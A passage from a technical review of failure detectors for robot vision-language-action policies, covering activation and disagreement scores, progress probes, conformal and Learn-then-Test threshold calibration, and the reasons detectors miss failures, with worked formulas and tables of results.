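The second half of VLA-FAIL looks for unfamiliar activations. Just before its output, the policy represents each planned movement by a list of 1,024 numbers. After training, the researchers run the demonstrations through the policy once and record the mean μ of each list and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new list z, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, the same measure that the UR5e wear study applied to reconstruction errors:

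score = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

VLA-FAIL takes the largest value over all the planned movements. It also feeds the policy the same random noise every time it computes these lists. Otherwise, the activations would vary from step to step even if the image stayed the same.

Either score can set off the alarm, because the two are meant to catch different failures. Disagreement rises when the robot moves jerkily. The activation score does better when the robot keeps repeating a hopeless movement, since those plans match each other perfectly. The extra computation lengthened each planning step from 136 to 139 milliseconds for a VLA called X-VLA, and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for a larger one called π0.5. Preparation took a little over an hour.

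Seligmann and colleagues tested both policies on physical tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts for each policy and task. They set aside 20 successful rollouts for calibration and aimed for a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives results for five of the tasks. Blocks and Stack T require precision, Drawer and Kitchen are long, multi-stage tasks, and in Mixer the robot must follow a written instruction.

| Task | X-VLA: miss rate | X-VLA: false-alarm rate | π0.5: miss rate | π0.5: false-alarm rate |
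|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 48% | 0% | 18% | 14% |
| Drawer | 4% | 7% | 31% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Stack T | 11% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Mixer | 8% | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The same detector missed 8% of failures with one policy and 67% with the other on the same task. Small samples explain some of this difference, because with 20 calibration rollouts, one unusual success can raise the threshold enough for the detector to miss many failures. Small samples also make some false-alarm rates uninformative. For X-VLA on Stack T, the accuracy figures imply that only one successful rollout, or perhaps two, remained for testing after calibration, so the 0% false-alarm rate is based on almost no data.

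No method performed best in every test, even on the same rollouts with the same target. On Mixer with π0.5, FIPER's entropy score missed only 23% of failures and flagged 1% of successes, far better than VLA-FAIL. On Stack T with the same policy, it missed 70% of failures, twice as many as VLA-FAIL, and raised more false alarms. On Drawer with π0.5, the activation score alone missed 39% of failures and flagged 12% of successes. Letting the disagreement score trigger the alarm as well cut the misses to 31% but raised the false alarms to 33%.

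In a much larger simulated test that changed the conditions of standard tasks to see how well the policies adapted, VLA-FAIL caught between 74% and 99% of failures. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 48% to 89%.

Both scores can miss a failure when the robot confidently does the wrong thing. If it stops early or ignores its instruction, its activations may look normal and its successive plans may agree. Seligmann and colleagues state that VLA-FAIL, like the methods they compared it with, offers no formal safety guarantee, and conclude that its predictions alone aren't enough for safety-critical uses, especially around people.

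### A small network trained on successes and failures

A network that also trains on failed rollouts can learn to tell harmless novelties from dangerous ones if the training data includes enough failures.

Marking the moment when a rollout went wrong is tedious, so SAFE, a detector from 2025, uses only the easier record of whether the rollout failed. It trains a small network on the policy's activations and labels every moment of a failed rollout "failure". If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the successful grasp is still labeled a failure. One version, SAFE-MLP, reduces this problem by giving later moments more weight, but that helps only if things go wrong late.

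Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a way to use the same cheap labels without assuming that every moment of a failed rollout was bad. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, averages the activations over short windows and passes them to an LSTM, which outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. Training penalises two things. The first penalty compares a failed rollout with a successful one:

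penalty = max(0, m − highest score in the failed rollout + highest score in the successful rollout)

The margin m is the target gap between the peak scores of a failed rollout and a successful one. If the failed rollout peaks at 0.7 and the successful one at 0.4, the gap is 0.3, so a margin of 1 gives a penalty of 0.7. Training adjusts the network to raise the first peak and lower the second. The peak can occur anywhere in the failed rollout, so the network can learn to use whichever moment best separates failures from successes.

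The second penalty applies to the scores in the rest of the failed rollout. The software treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and applies the penalty unless the average score afterwards exceeds the average before by a set margin, such as 0.5. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 would avoid the penalty. The sharpest rise comes at the fourth score, and the average is 0.13 before that score and 0.75 from it onwards.

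In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, the first penalty alone gave a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, and both together gave 84.3%. The second alone gave only 57.9%, because the sharpest rise has no particular meaning until the network has been trained with the first penalty to recognise signs of failure. When the researchers labelled every moment of a failed rollout as a failure without changing other settings, balanced accuracy fell by 19 percentage points.

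The next table shows balanced accuracy on tasks the detectors had not trained on. LIBERO-10 and VLABench are sets of simulated tasks, and the last two columns come from a physical arm. Each figure is an average over false-alarm targets of 15, 20 and 25%, so the figures can't be compared with the results for VLA-FAIL or FIPER above.

| Detector | LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | LIBERO-10, π0 | VLABench, π0.5 | Robot, cube tasks | Robot, kitchen tasks |
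|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 83% | 89% | 71% | 91% | 97% |
| SAFE-MLP | 78% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 88% |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 55% | 68% | 67% | 66% | 84% |
| FIPER's entropy score | 60% | 61% | 59% | not tested | not tested |
| STAC | 62% | 49% | 59% | not tested | not tested |

Park and colleagues left the last two methods out of the robot tests because sampling repeated plans took too long. They also gave the FAIL-Detect score some failure data to make the comparison fairer, so that row doesn't show the original method's performance. Hide-and-Seek's lead varied between tests. On VLABench, a simple measure of distance to the nearest training examples reached 70%, almost level with Hide-and-Seek. On cube tasks that the detectors had trained on, SAFE-MLP scored 99% and Hide-and-Seek 97%. A factory that runs one job for months would care more about performance on familiar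 tasks than on new ones.

Hide-and-Seek adds only about a millisecond per step. The main burden is collecting failures to train it on. Failures were common in the laboratory, where π0.5 succeeded in 61% of the cube rollouts and 64% of the kitchen ones, rates too low for production. In another comparison, SAFE trained on 300 failed rollouts for six tasks. A production cell that failed once in a hundred cycles would need 30,000 cycles to produce that many.

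*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison, and its results independently support training on failures. On six simulated VLABench tasks with π0.5, FAIL-Detect's noise score had an AUROC of 0.90 when its training covered all the tasks, but only 0.63 on tasks left out of training. SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. What a detector learns from successful runs seems to be largely specific to the task, while some signs of failure carry over to other tasks.

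### Judging progress

A robot can fail without doing anything strange, for example by hovering over a part or repeating a grasp that never quite closes. A detector could catch such failures by estimating how much of the task remains and checking whether the robot is on schedule.

Progress Probes, the detector that Bhardwaj and colleagues developed, reads this estimate from the VLA's activations. The training labels cost nothing. In a successful rollout that lasts T steps, the share of the task remaining at step t is

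remaining = 1 − t / T

This falls steadily from 1 to 0. The probe itself is about as simple as a learned detector can be. It multiplies each activation in one layer of the VLA by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Ordinary linear regression finds the weights, so nobody has to train another neural network. The failure score compares the probe's estimate with the normal schedule:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful rollout)

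If successful rollouts take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate that 70% remains gives a score of 0.3. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and raises no alarm.

The formula also makes the score depend partly on elapsed time. Suppose that the same robot is still working at step 120 and the probe estimates that 10% of the task remains. The schedule gives −20% at that point, so the score is again 0.3, even though the robot may be about to finish. This helps to detect a stuck robot, but it may penalise a success that needed a second attempt. It could also inflate the test results, because failed rollouts often run until time is up, and Bhardwaj and colleagues judge each rollout by its highest score. Römer and colleagues noticed a similar effect in STAC, which adds up its scores over the whole rollout. They concluded that STAC recognised failures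 mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained and calibrated the probe on 300 successful simulated rollouts, 50 for each of six tasks, and tested it on 600 others, half of them failures. They report an AUROC of 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on six physical tasks. The VLA already computes the activations when it plans a movement, so the probe adds almost no computation. It ran between 5 and 20,000 times faster than monitors built on a separate large model.

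A detector can also use a world model, a network that predicts what the sensors will show next if the robot makes a given movement. The prediction error is the failure score, as with the LSTM detectors. RAPT, originally a detector for walking humanoid robots, does this using only the robot's own positions. Seligmann and colleagues adapted it to arms and compared it with VLA-FAIL on four physical tasks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise the alarms remain as a detector catches more of the failures (1 is best). RAPT averaged 0.85 with X-VLA and 0.71 with π0.5, against 0.94 and 0.77 for VLA-FAIL, though RAPT did better on two of the tasks with π0.5.

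RAPT does not observe the parts the robot handles, so it would detect a dropped screw only if the drop changed how the arm moved. Predicting camera images would cover such cases, but Seligmann and colleagues consider that approach resource-intensive and noisy. Römer and colleagues describe an earlier detector that used the image features of a visual world model and needed examples of failure for training.

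The most direct way to judge progress is to give the camera frames so far to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and ask it whether the task is failing. This requires no access to the policy and no training on the task. Park and colleagues tested this approach on the LIBERO-10 tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, against 84% for Hide-and-Seek, and each judgement took 2.3 seconds.

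The test was rather harsh on the external model because it counted a rollout as a failure if the model reported failure on even one frame. A single mistake in a long successful rollout therefore produced a false alarm. Requiring several failure reports in a row or using a larger model might have reduced these false alarms, but either change would probably have delayed the alarm further. Römer and colleagues raise the related objection that such models recognise an error only once it is visible, when the robot may already have dropped the part.

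Models outside the policy can catch failures that leave no trace in its activations or plans. For example, VLA-FAIL may not flag a robot that smoothly puts the wrong part in the box, but an outside model given the instruction can compare it with the camera image. Seligmann and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two kinds of detector. The work that introduced STAC had already done so, using the plan comparison to catch erratic movement and a vision-language model to catch a lack of progress.

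## Setting the alarm threshold and what its guarantee covers

A failure score ranks moments from less to more suspicious, but its value has no fixed meaning. The earlier worked examples include a reconstruction error of 1.56, a sum of squares of 25 and a progress gap of 0.3, none of which is a probability of failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, note that a failure score need not be a probability. Scores from their own detector, VLA-TuG, always lie between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such attempts fail. During training, they reweighted the moments labelled as failures to balance them against the others, which shifts the scores.

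A threshold of 0.5 has no special status. Engineers have to measure the scores that ordinary successful work produces and set the threshold accordingly. This step, called calibration, uses held-out rollouts, which were not used to train the detector.

### Calibrating on successful rollouts

Conformal prediction is a fixed procedure for setting the alarm threshold. For example, engineers might have 99 held-out successful rollouts and want at most 5% of future successful rollouts to set off the alarm.

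1. Run the detector on all 99 rollouts and write down the highest score in each.
2. Sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Add 1 to the number of rollouts and multiply by 1 minus the target, rounding up if necessary. Here, 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Set the threshold at the 95th smallest number.

This works because adding the highest score of a new successful rollout makes a list of 100 scores. If the new rollout took place under the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works or on whether its scores follow a bell curve.

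Engineers use each rollout's highest score because a single alarm at any point in a successful rollout counts as a false alarm. If they allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 30 independent checks, 79% of successful rollouts would have at least one.

The added 1 in the third step matters when there are few rollouts. With 20 rollouts, taking 95% of them without adding 1 would set the threshold at the 19th smallest score. A new success would then exceed the threshold with a probability of 2 in 21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% target. Adding 1 moves the threshold to the 20th smallest score, which lowers the probability to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that tracks the objects in a scene, omits this correction, so its developers treat their target as approximate.

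A very low target false-alarm rate requires many successful rollouts. For a rate of 0.1%, the recipe works only with at least 999 successes. With 998, the threshold would have to be the 999th smallest of 998 numbers, which doesn't exist, so the usual convention is to set it to infinity, and the detector never raises an alarm. At one minute per rollout, 999 successes take about 17 hours of robot time.

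### One calibration set and the average of many

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 rollouts the engineers might have collected, but they normally collect only one set. If that set happens to contain few rollouts with high scores, the threshold will be too low, and the false-alarm rate will be above 5% for as long as that threshold is in use.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the size of this variation. Across calibration sets, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution, a curve confined between 0 and 1. If α is the target and n is the number of rollouts,

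standard deviation = √(α × (1 − α) / (n + 2))

For a 5% target and 99 rollouts, the standard deviation of the true rate is √(0.0475 / 101), or about 2.2 percentage points. Under the same distribution, the true rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and nearly a 10% chance of being above 8%.

The next table shows how the result changes with the number of rollouts. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the formula for the averages and the spread for small sets, where rounding matters.

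| Successful rollouts | Threshold for a 5% target | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Lowest target possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None exists | – | – | 9.1% |
| 20 | Highest score | 4.8% | 4.5 points | 4.8% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 5.0% | 2.2 points | 1.0% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 0.1% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, but robot experiments usually have far fewer. Even 999 rollouts are barely enough for a 0.1% target, because the threshold is a single rollout's highest score, which leaves a 37% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1%.

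*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The researchers randomly split their successful rollouts in half 32 times, computed a threshold from one half each time, and averaged the 32 thresholds. The average depends less on any one split, but it can't correct for the full set of rollouts being unusual.

### Thresholds that change during a task

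Scores often rise in the rougher phases of a task even when the task is going well. A single threshold must allow for the highest of these normal peaks, so it may be too lenient the rest of the time. Römer and colleagues call using a single threshold simple but conservative.

A threshold can instead follow the normal course of the score. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a detector for long tasks, computes it as

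threshold at step t = mean score at step t + q × usual spread at step t

The mean and spread come from successful rollouts. To find q, the engineers record the furthest each calibration rollout's score rose above the mean, measured in spreads. They then pick q from these numbers much as they would pick a constant threshold. With 99 rollouts and a 5% target, the conformal method sets q to the 95th smallest. Because each rollout contributes its largest deviation, the target still applies to the whole rollout.

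The invented figures below are for inserting a part, with q = 3.

| Phase | Mean score | Usual spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to the hole | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Pushing the part in | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With a threshold that changes during the task, a score of 0.5 raises an alarm while the robot is moving toward the hole. A constant threshold would have to be near 0.9 to avoid false alarms during normal insertions, so it would miss this warning.

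The method's guarantee holds strictly only if the mean and spread come from different rollouts than the ones that determine q, since rollouts lie closer to their own average than a new one does. *Foresight* uses a single calibration set for both. The method also assumes that every rollout reaches the same stage of the task at the same step. If the robot pauses briefly, the detector may compare a normal insertion with the threshold for free movement and raise a false alarm.

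A varying threshold isn't always better than a constant one in practice. Podolinsky and colleagues compared the two on simulated tasks like those used for training, with a false-alarm target of 20%. The constant threshold caught 73% of failures in time with a 19% false-alarm rate, while the varying one caught 54% with an 18% false-alarm rate.

### What a limit on false alarms leaves out

FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE (2025) all use conformal thresholds based on successful rollouts, so any guarantee they have covers only false alarms. Even a useless detector can satisfy such a guarantee. If the failure score were a random number, a detector with a 5% false-alarm target would raise alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, as intended, but it would miss about 95% of failed ones.

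For the same reason, a 5% target does not imply an alarm precision of 95%.

Even the limit on false alarms is an average over everything in the calibration set. Suppose a tenth of a cell's successful attempts involve an awkward, flexible part. The detector could raise a false alarm on half of those attempts and none of the others, and the overall rate would still be 5%. Engineers can reduce this unevenness by calibrating each task separately, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), but each task then needs its own set of rollouts.

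The guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same. According to the study of two-armed robots, it does not strictly hold in use, because hardware wears, sensors drift, and surroundings and operators' habits change. Successive rollouts may also resemble each other more than randomly drawn ones would. For STAC, which adds up its scores over a rollout, the guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* covers only rollouts up to a fixed maximum length.

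Recalibration takes fairly little effort when it needs only a hundred or so successful runs. But somebody first has to notice that conditions have changed, and until then the detector may give too many false alarms or too few alarms overall.

### Why limiting misses takes recorded failures

Engineers can limit the miss rate by applying the conformal procedure to failed rollouts. Suppose they have 39 failed rollouts and want to miss at most 5% of future failures. They record the highest score in each rollout before the failure occurred and set the threshold at the second smallest of these scores. When a new failure's highest score is ranked with the other 39, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places. The detector misses the failure only if that score takes one of the lowest two places, which has a probability of 2 in 40, or 5%.

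Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tested this approach on driving data and simulated robot grasps. The grasp tests used an existing network that estimates from a depth image whether the gripper will pick up an object. With the limit on missed failures set at 5%, the warning system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Raising the limit to 10% increased the missed failures to 10% and reduced the false alarms to 4%.

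They then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95%. A useless detector can therefore satisfy a limit on misses alone as easily as a limit on false alarms alone.

Successful rollouts can't replace failed ones, because they show only how successes score. A thousand successes can't rule out a kind of failure that scores lower than all of them, as badly placed parts often did in the polishing test described earlier. Without recorded failures, the only way to guarantee a low miss rate is to raise the alarm almost every time.

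Luo and colleagues worked out how much a few failures help. With T recorded failures and a miss limit of ε, the false-alarm rate can't be guaranteed to fall below

1 − (T + 1) × ε

With no recorded failures and a 5% limit on missed failures, the lowest possible false alarm rate is 95% of successful runs. With nine recorded failures it is 50%. A new failure's score is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the ranking, so a detector that stays silent only for the lowest place misses 10% of failures, twice the limit. To halve the misses, it has to raise the alarm at random half of the time however low the score is, which causes false alarms in at least half of successful runs. The lower limit reaches zero at 19 recorded failures. Luo and colleagues proved this for detectors that use only the order of the scores and suspect that it holds for all detectors.

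For a 5% limit, the recommended calibration set includes about 30 failures. Engineers can provoke some of these, because failures can be more common in the calibration set than in production, but the provoked failures have to resemble the real ones.

### Learning from a person who stops the robot

Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and when it began. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked a person to watch recordings and stop each one when the robot's behaviour became unsafe. They used the robot's state at that moment as an example of an unsafe state.

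Their detector compares the robot's current state with the examples:

score = distance to the nearest unsafe example − distance to the nearest safe example

Here a low score is the warning sign. To set the threshold, the researchers apply the same formula to each unsafe example, using its distance to the nearest other unsafe one. With 25 examples and a miss limit of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest of the 25 results. The same distances are used to build and calibrate the detector, so no failures have to be set aside, which matters when there are so few. Using all 25 examples allows a miss limit as low as 1 in 26, or 3.8%. A random forest performed about as well in one comparison, but it needed ten of the 25 examples for calibration, which raised the lowest possible limit to 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

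The tests used quadcopter drones rather than robot arms. In one simulation, a drone that didn't know where the obstacles were crashed in 52% of its flights. Using 25 recorded crashes and a 20% limit on missed failures, the detector warned in time to prevent every collision in 50 test flights. In another simulation, the researchers had to predict from camera images whether a drone would miss a gate. One researcher watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. They repeatedly built the detector from 30 stopped flights and 100 good ones, and the average rate of missed failures stayed within the chosen limits.

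An alarm counts as in time if it comes no later than the moment the person would have stopped the robot, so the useful warning time depends on how cautious that person is. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping the recording when a crash looks imminent, or marking a moment a few steps earlier.

The guarantee also depends on the kinds of failure in the recordings. In a simulated room with obstacles on two sides, the researchers varied how often the drone started on each side. The miss rate stayed close to the 5% limit when the recordings included collisions on both sides, even if only a quarter were on one side. But when the recordings included no collisions on one side, the miss rate rose steeply as collisions on that side became more common.

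### Limiting the chance of a bad detector

Conformal methods limit misses on average, but one unlucky set of recorded failures can still produce a detector that misses too many. Farid, Snyder and colleagues showed this in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), using a simple artificial problem with a 5% miss limit. The conformal detectors met the limit on average, but many exceeded it.

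Their alternative uses PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Instead of a single network, training produces a probability distribution over networks, and the system draws one from it for each new attempt. The theory then gives a limit on the average error of these networks:

true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N)

N is the number of training situations, and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky training set will break the limit. Engineers can make δ as small as they like. KL measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point, so the limit is looser when the networks have adapted heavily to the data. The limit applies to the detector the engineers actually have, except with probability δ.

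The added safety raises the error substantially. With δ set to 1%, the square-root term adds at least 3 percentage points for 5,000 training situations, and 20 points for 99.

Farid and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up mugs. They simulated 5,000 situations to choose the starting distribution and another 5,000 to train the detector. The arm used three policies, which failed in 12%, 22% and 49% of simulated attempts. The table gives the share of all attempts in which the detector missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

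| Policy | Guaranteed limit | Simulation | Physical arm, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Middle | 13.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| Worst | 14.2% | 11.8% | 13.3% |

The middle policy slightly exceeded its limit on the physical arm, but with 30 attempts, one error changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points. The physical arm and mugs also differed from the simulated ones, and the theory doesn't cover such differences.

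Total error, like plain accuracy, is misleading when failures are rare, so Farid and colleagues also derived separate limits for misses and false alarms. These limits are tighter when the data include more examples of the rarer outcome, which largely determines their tightness, so this method also needs recorded failures. Even the best mug policy would have failed about 600 times in 5,000 simulated attempts, far more failures than most factories will ever record for one job.

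### Testing a threshold against both limits

In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a way to limit several kinds of error at once and demonstrated it on image recognition and medical data. The limits can still fail if the calibration set is unlucky, but the user again chooses the chance of that. To apply the method to a failure detector, engineers list possible thresholds and start by assuming that each one breaks at least one limit. They accept a threshold only if the calibration data make that assumption very implausible.

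Suppose the limits are 20% for false alarms and 50% for missed or late detections, and the engineers have 40 successful and 40 failed rollouts. At one threshold, the detector raises a false alarm in one of the successes and is late or silent in ten of the failures. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of seeing at most one false alarm would be 0.15%. If the true rate of missed or late detections were 50%, the chance of seeing at most ten would be 0.11%. Whether the threshold passes depends on the larger of these two probabilities, called p-values.

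Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each test has to be stricter. Podolinsky and colleagues accept a 10% chance that at least one approved threshold breaks a limit. They start at 40 points on a list of 181 thresholds and move upwards from each point until a threshold fails. Dividing the 10% among the 40 starting points leaves 0.25% for each test, and the threshold in the example still passes. With two false alarms instead of one, its p-value would be 0.8% and it would fail, even though two false alarms in 40 is only 5%.

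If no threshold passes, the method returns none, so the engineers know before installation that the detector and the data can't support the limits they asked for. A conformal threshold for false alarms doesn't show whether the limit on misses can be met.

### How VLA-TuG works

VLA-TuG, which Podolinsky and colleagues published in November 2026, uses the activations of a VLA, as SAFE and Hide-and-Seek do. At each planning step, it averages the activations separately for each of two camera views and for the written instruction, giving three lists of 2,048 numbers. An LSTM processes these lists in sequence. One small network then turns the LSTM's output into a failure score, and another predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. The detector takes about 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor, and training takes seven seconds.

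To get an alarm before the failure, the researchers labelled every moment of a failed rollout up to the failure as a warning sign and discarded everything after it. A network that also trains on the aftermath may learn to recognise a cup on the floor rather than a grip that is about to slip. On LIBERO-X, a varied set of simulated tasks, three other ways of labelling reduced early detection by 24 to 50% on average. The worst of them also labelled the moments after the failure. The differences were slight on the smaller LIBERO-10 set.

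This training needs the time of each failure. Gemini, Google's AI model, labeled the videos with the type of each failure and the time it became apparent, at a cost of about one cent per failed rollout. Where there was no single mistake, it marked the point at which a human operator would take over. "In time" therefore means before the time Gemini marked. Moving all the failure times one or two seconds later did not change VLA-TuG's ranking on LIBERO-X.

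The predicted failure type could help the person who answers the alarm, but it is only a rough guide. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the detector's top three guesses included the correct type in 56 to 60% of cases, compared with 43% for random guessing among seven groups of types.

### Results on familiar and unseen tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, each with a different data split. Every calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. For each false-alarm limit, they looked for the highest share of failures that they could guarantee to catch in time in at least half of the runs. The last two columns show the average false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught in time.

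| Limit on false alarms | Guaranteed share caught in time | Runs with an accepted threshold | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5%, 39% | 10%, 27% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10%, 58% | 16%, 37% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15%, 68% | 25%, 51% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31%, 85% | 59%, 78% |

On familiar tasks, every run with an accepted threshold stayed within both limits, but the limits are loose. A guarantee to catch 35% of failures in time allows the detector to miss the other 65% or catch them late. No run could guarantee both a 10% false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate.

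No guarantee applies to unseen tasks, because they differ from the calibration data. With the false-alarm limit set at 20%, five of the seven runs still stayed within it, and four caught the required share of failures. With a constant conformal threshold and the same limit, only three of 14 runs stayed within it.

Part of this advantage arises because the thresholds accepted by Learn then Test raise fewer alarms. On familiar tasks, they gave 10% false alarms, against 19% for the conformal thresholds, which left more room for an increase on new tasks. They also caught fewer failures in time on familiar tasks, 58% against 73%. The comparison leaves out the seven runs in which Learn then Test accepted no threshold, which may have been the harder ones.

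Limits on both kinds of error also give a lower limit on alarm precision. If π is the share of rollouts that fail, β the guaranteed share of failures caught and α the limit on false alarms,

precision ≥ π × β / (π × β + (1 − π) × α)

The 20% and 35% limits guaranteed a precision of 71%. This guarantee held in all seven runs with an accepted threshold, on both familiar and unseen tasks. But well over half of the calibration rollouts were failures, and in a cell where 2% of attempts fail, the same limits would guarantee a precision of only about 3%.

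The researchers also tested VLA-TuG on a physical arm with eight tabletop tasks, such as putting a mushroom on a plate. The policy failed in 254 of 399 rollouts, which left only 12 to 14 successes for each calibration. Learn then Test could not reliably certify limits on both errors from so few successes. Even if none of 14 successes raised an alarm, the p-value for a 20% false-alarm limit would be 4.4%, far above the 0.25% needed to pass.

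Early detection could still be measured without a certified threshold, across false-alarm rates of up to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100 on this measure, and guessing at the start of each rollout would score 20. VLA-TuG scored 48 on the familiar physical tasks and 26 on tasks left out of training.

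## Why failures are missed or caught too late

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures in exchange for more false alarms, but only if failing attempts score higher than successful ones while there is still time to act. Often they don't, because the attempt may look normal, a change in the robot's work cell may have shifted the scores, or whatever caused the policy's error may also have caused an error in the detector. Other failures raise the score too late, for example after the robot has dropped the part.

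### Failures that look normal

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a set of simulated tests of how well robots recover from mistakes, includes a robot that fails to grasp a black bowl and carries its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. According to the paper, policies do not reliably check whether a movement achieved its purpose, so they follow the original plan even after the grasp has failed. The arm moves much as it would if it were holding the bowl, so an anomaly detector has little to detect.

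The table shows what a detector does if it measures only how unfamiliar an attempt looks.

| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | Bowl reaches the plate as usual: no alarm, correctly | Empty gripper makes the usual trip: **missed failure** |
| Looks unfamiliar | Robot works around a mug that somebody left on the table: **false alarm** | Bowl rolls away and the robot jabs at the table: alarm, correctly |

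No threshold fixes both errors, because the harmless mug scores higher than the empty gripper.

Römer and colleagues checked how well FIPER's two scores work in these cases. They sorted rollouts by outcome and by whether they had deliberately changed the conditions, such as the size of the blocks. On average, both scores were higher for failures under ordinary conditions than for successes under changed ones, as a detector requires. But an attempt that starts under ordinary conditions can still end in an unfamiliar scene, such as a block lying on its side, so the test doesn't isolate failures that look normal throughout. Good separation on average also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. A rival detector that grouped familiar observations into clusters separated the average success from the average failure quite well, yet it flagged 76% of successful rollouts.

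Nobody seems to have measured how common normal-looking failures are, but *Body and Soul* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often robots fail because they do the wrong thing. The researchers examined 193 of 893 failed attempts at simulated household tasks. They estimate that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the order of steps or its own progress in 19%. Most of the rest were physical errors such as bad grasps.

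A detector can catch more of the failures that look normal by checking whether each movement has its expected effect. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does this for a simulated robot with an arm on a moving base. The policy plans 50 movements at a time, and the robot makes ten per second, so the policy gets no new image for five seconds. Meanwhile, a separate world model predicts how the images should change over the next few steps if the planned movements work. If the gripper has closed on a bowl and the arm rises but the bowl stays on the table, the image doesn't match the prediction, even if it looks ordinary. A small network turns the mismatches from the last 32 steps into a failure score.

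Liu and colleagues compared this score with the best signal they could read from the policy itself when it made its plan. They did not deliberately disturb any of the attempts in this test, which included both failures and successes.

| Signal from the policy | World model's score | Share of attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 25% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48% |
| High | Low | 14% | 10% |
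| High | High | 9% | 16% |

The policy gave no warning in 74% of the failures. The world model detected about two thirds of those, leaving a quarter of all failures in which neither signal was high. Some of these may have been wrong-target errors, since a robot that reaches for the wrong bowl moves exactly as planned and the world model's predictions are correct. On physical robots, Seligmann and colleagues also found failures in which both of VLA-FAIL's scores stayed normal for too long.

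### New conditions, old threshold

Suppose a detector calls for help when a score exceeds 0.6, and crooked insertions usually score about 0.7. The factory replaces its lamps, and under the new light the same crooked insertions score 0.5. The detector misses them, although the robot and the task are unchanged. If the new light had raised the scores instead, good insertions would have set off the alarm.

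Recalibrating after such a change can also cause misses. Xu and colleagues found that successful attempts by their physical robots scored higher under changed starting conditions, so they set a separate threshold for each condition. A single threshold would have had to exceed those higher scores, which could let failures under ordinary conditions go undetected. A new task may have no calibration data. VLA-TuG, for instance, detected 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks but only 37% on unseen ones.

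Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a detector for such changes. They started from *SAFE*, the small network that reads a VLA's activations, and added contrast sets, which are rollouts with deliberate changes to the scene or the instruction. In simulation, they added objects to the table without blocking the robot's path, and had ChatGPT write three new versions of each instruction. On a physical arm, they changed "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl", added a plush toy or a marker pen, and changed the background. They sometimes changed the scene and the wording together.

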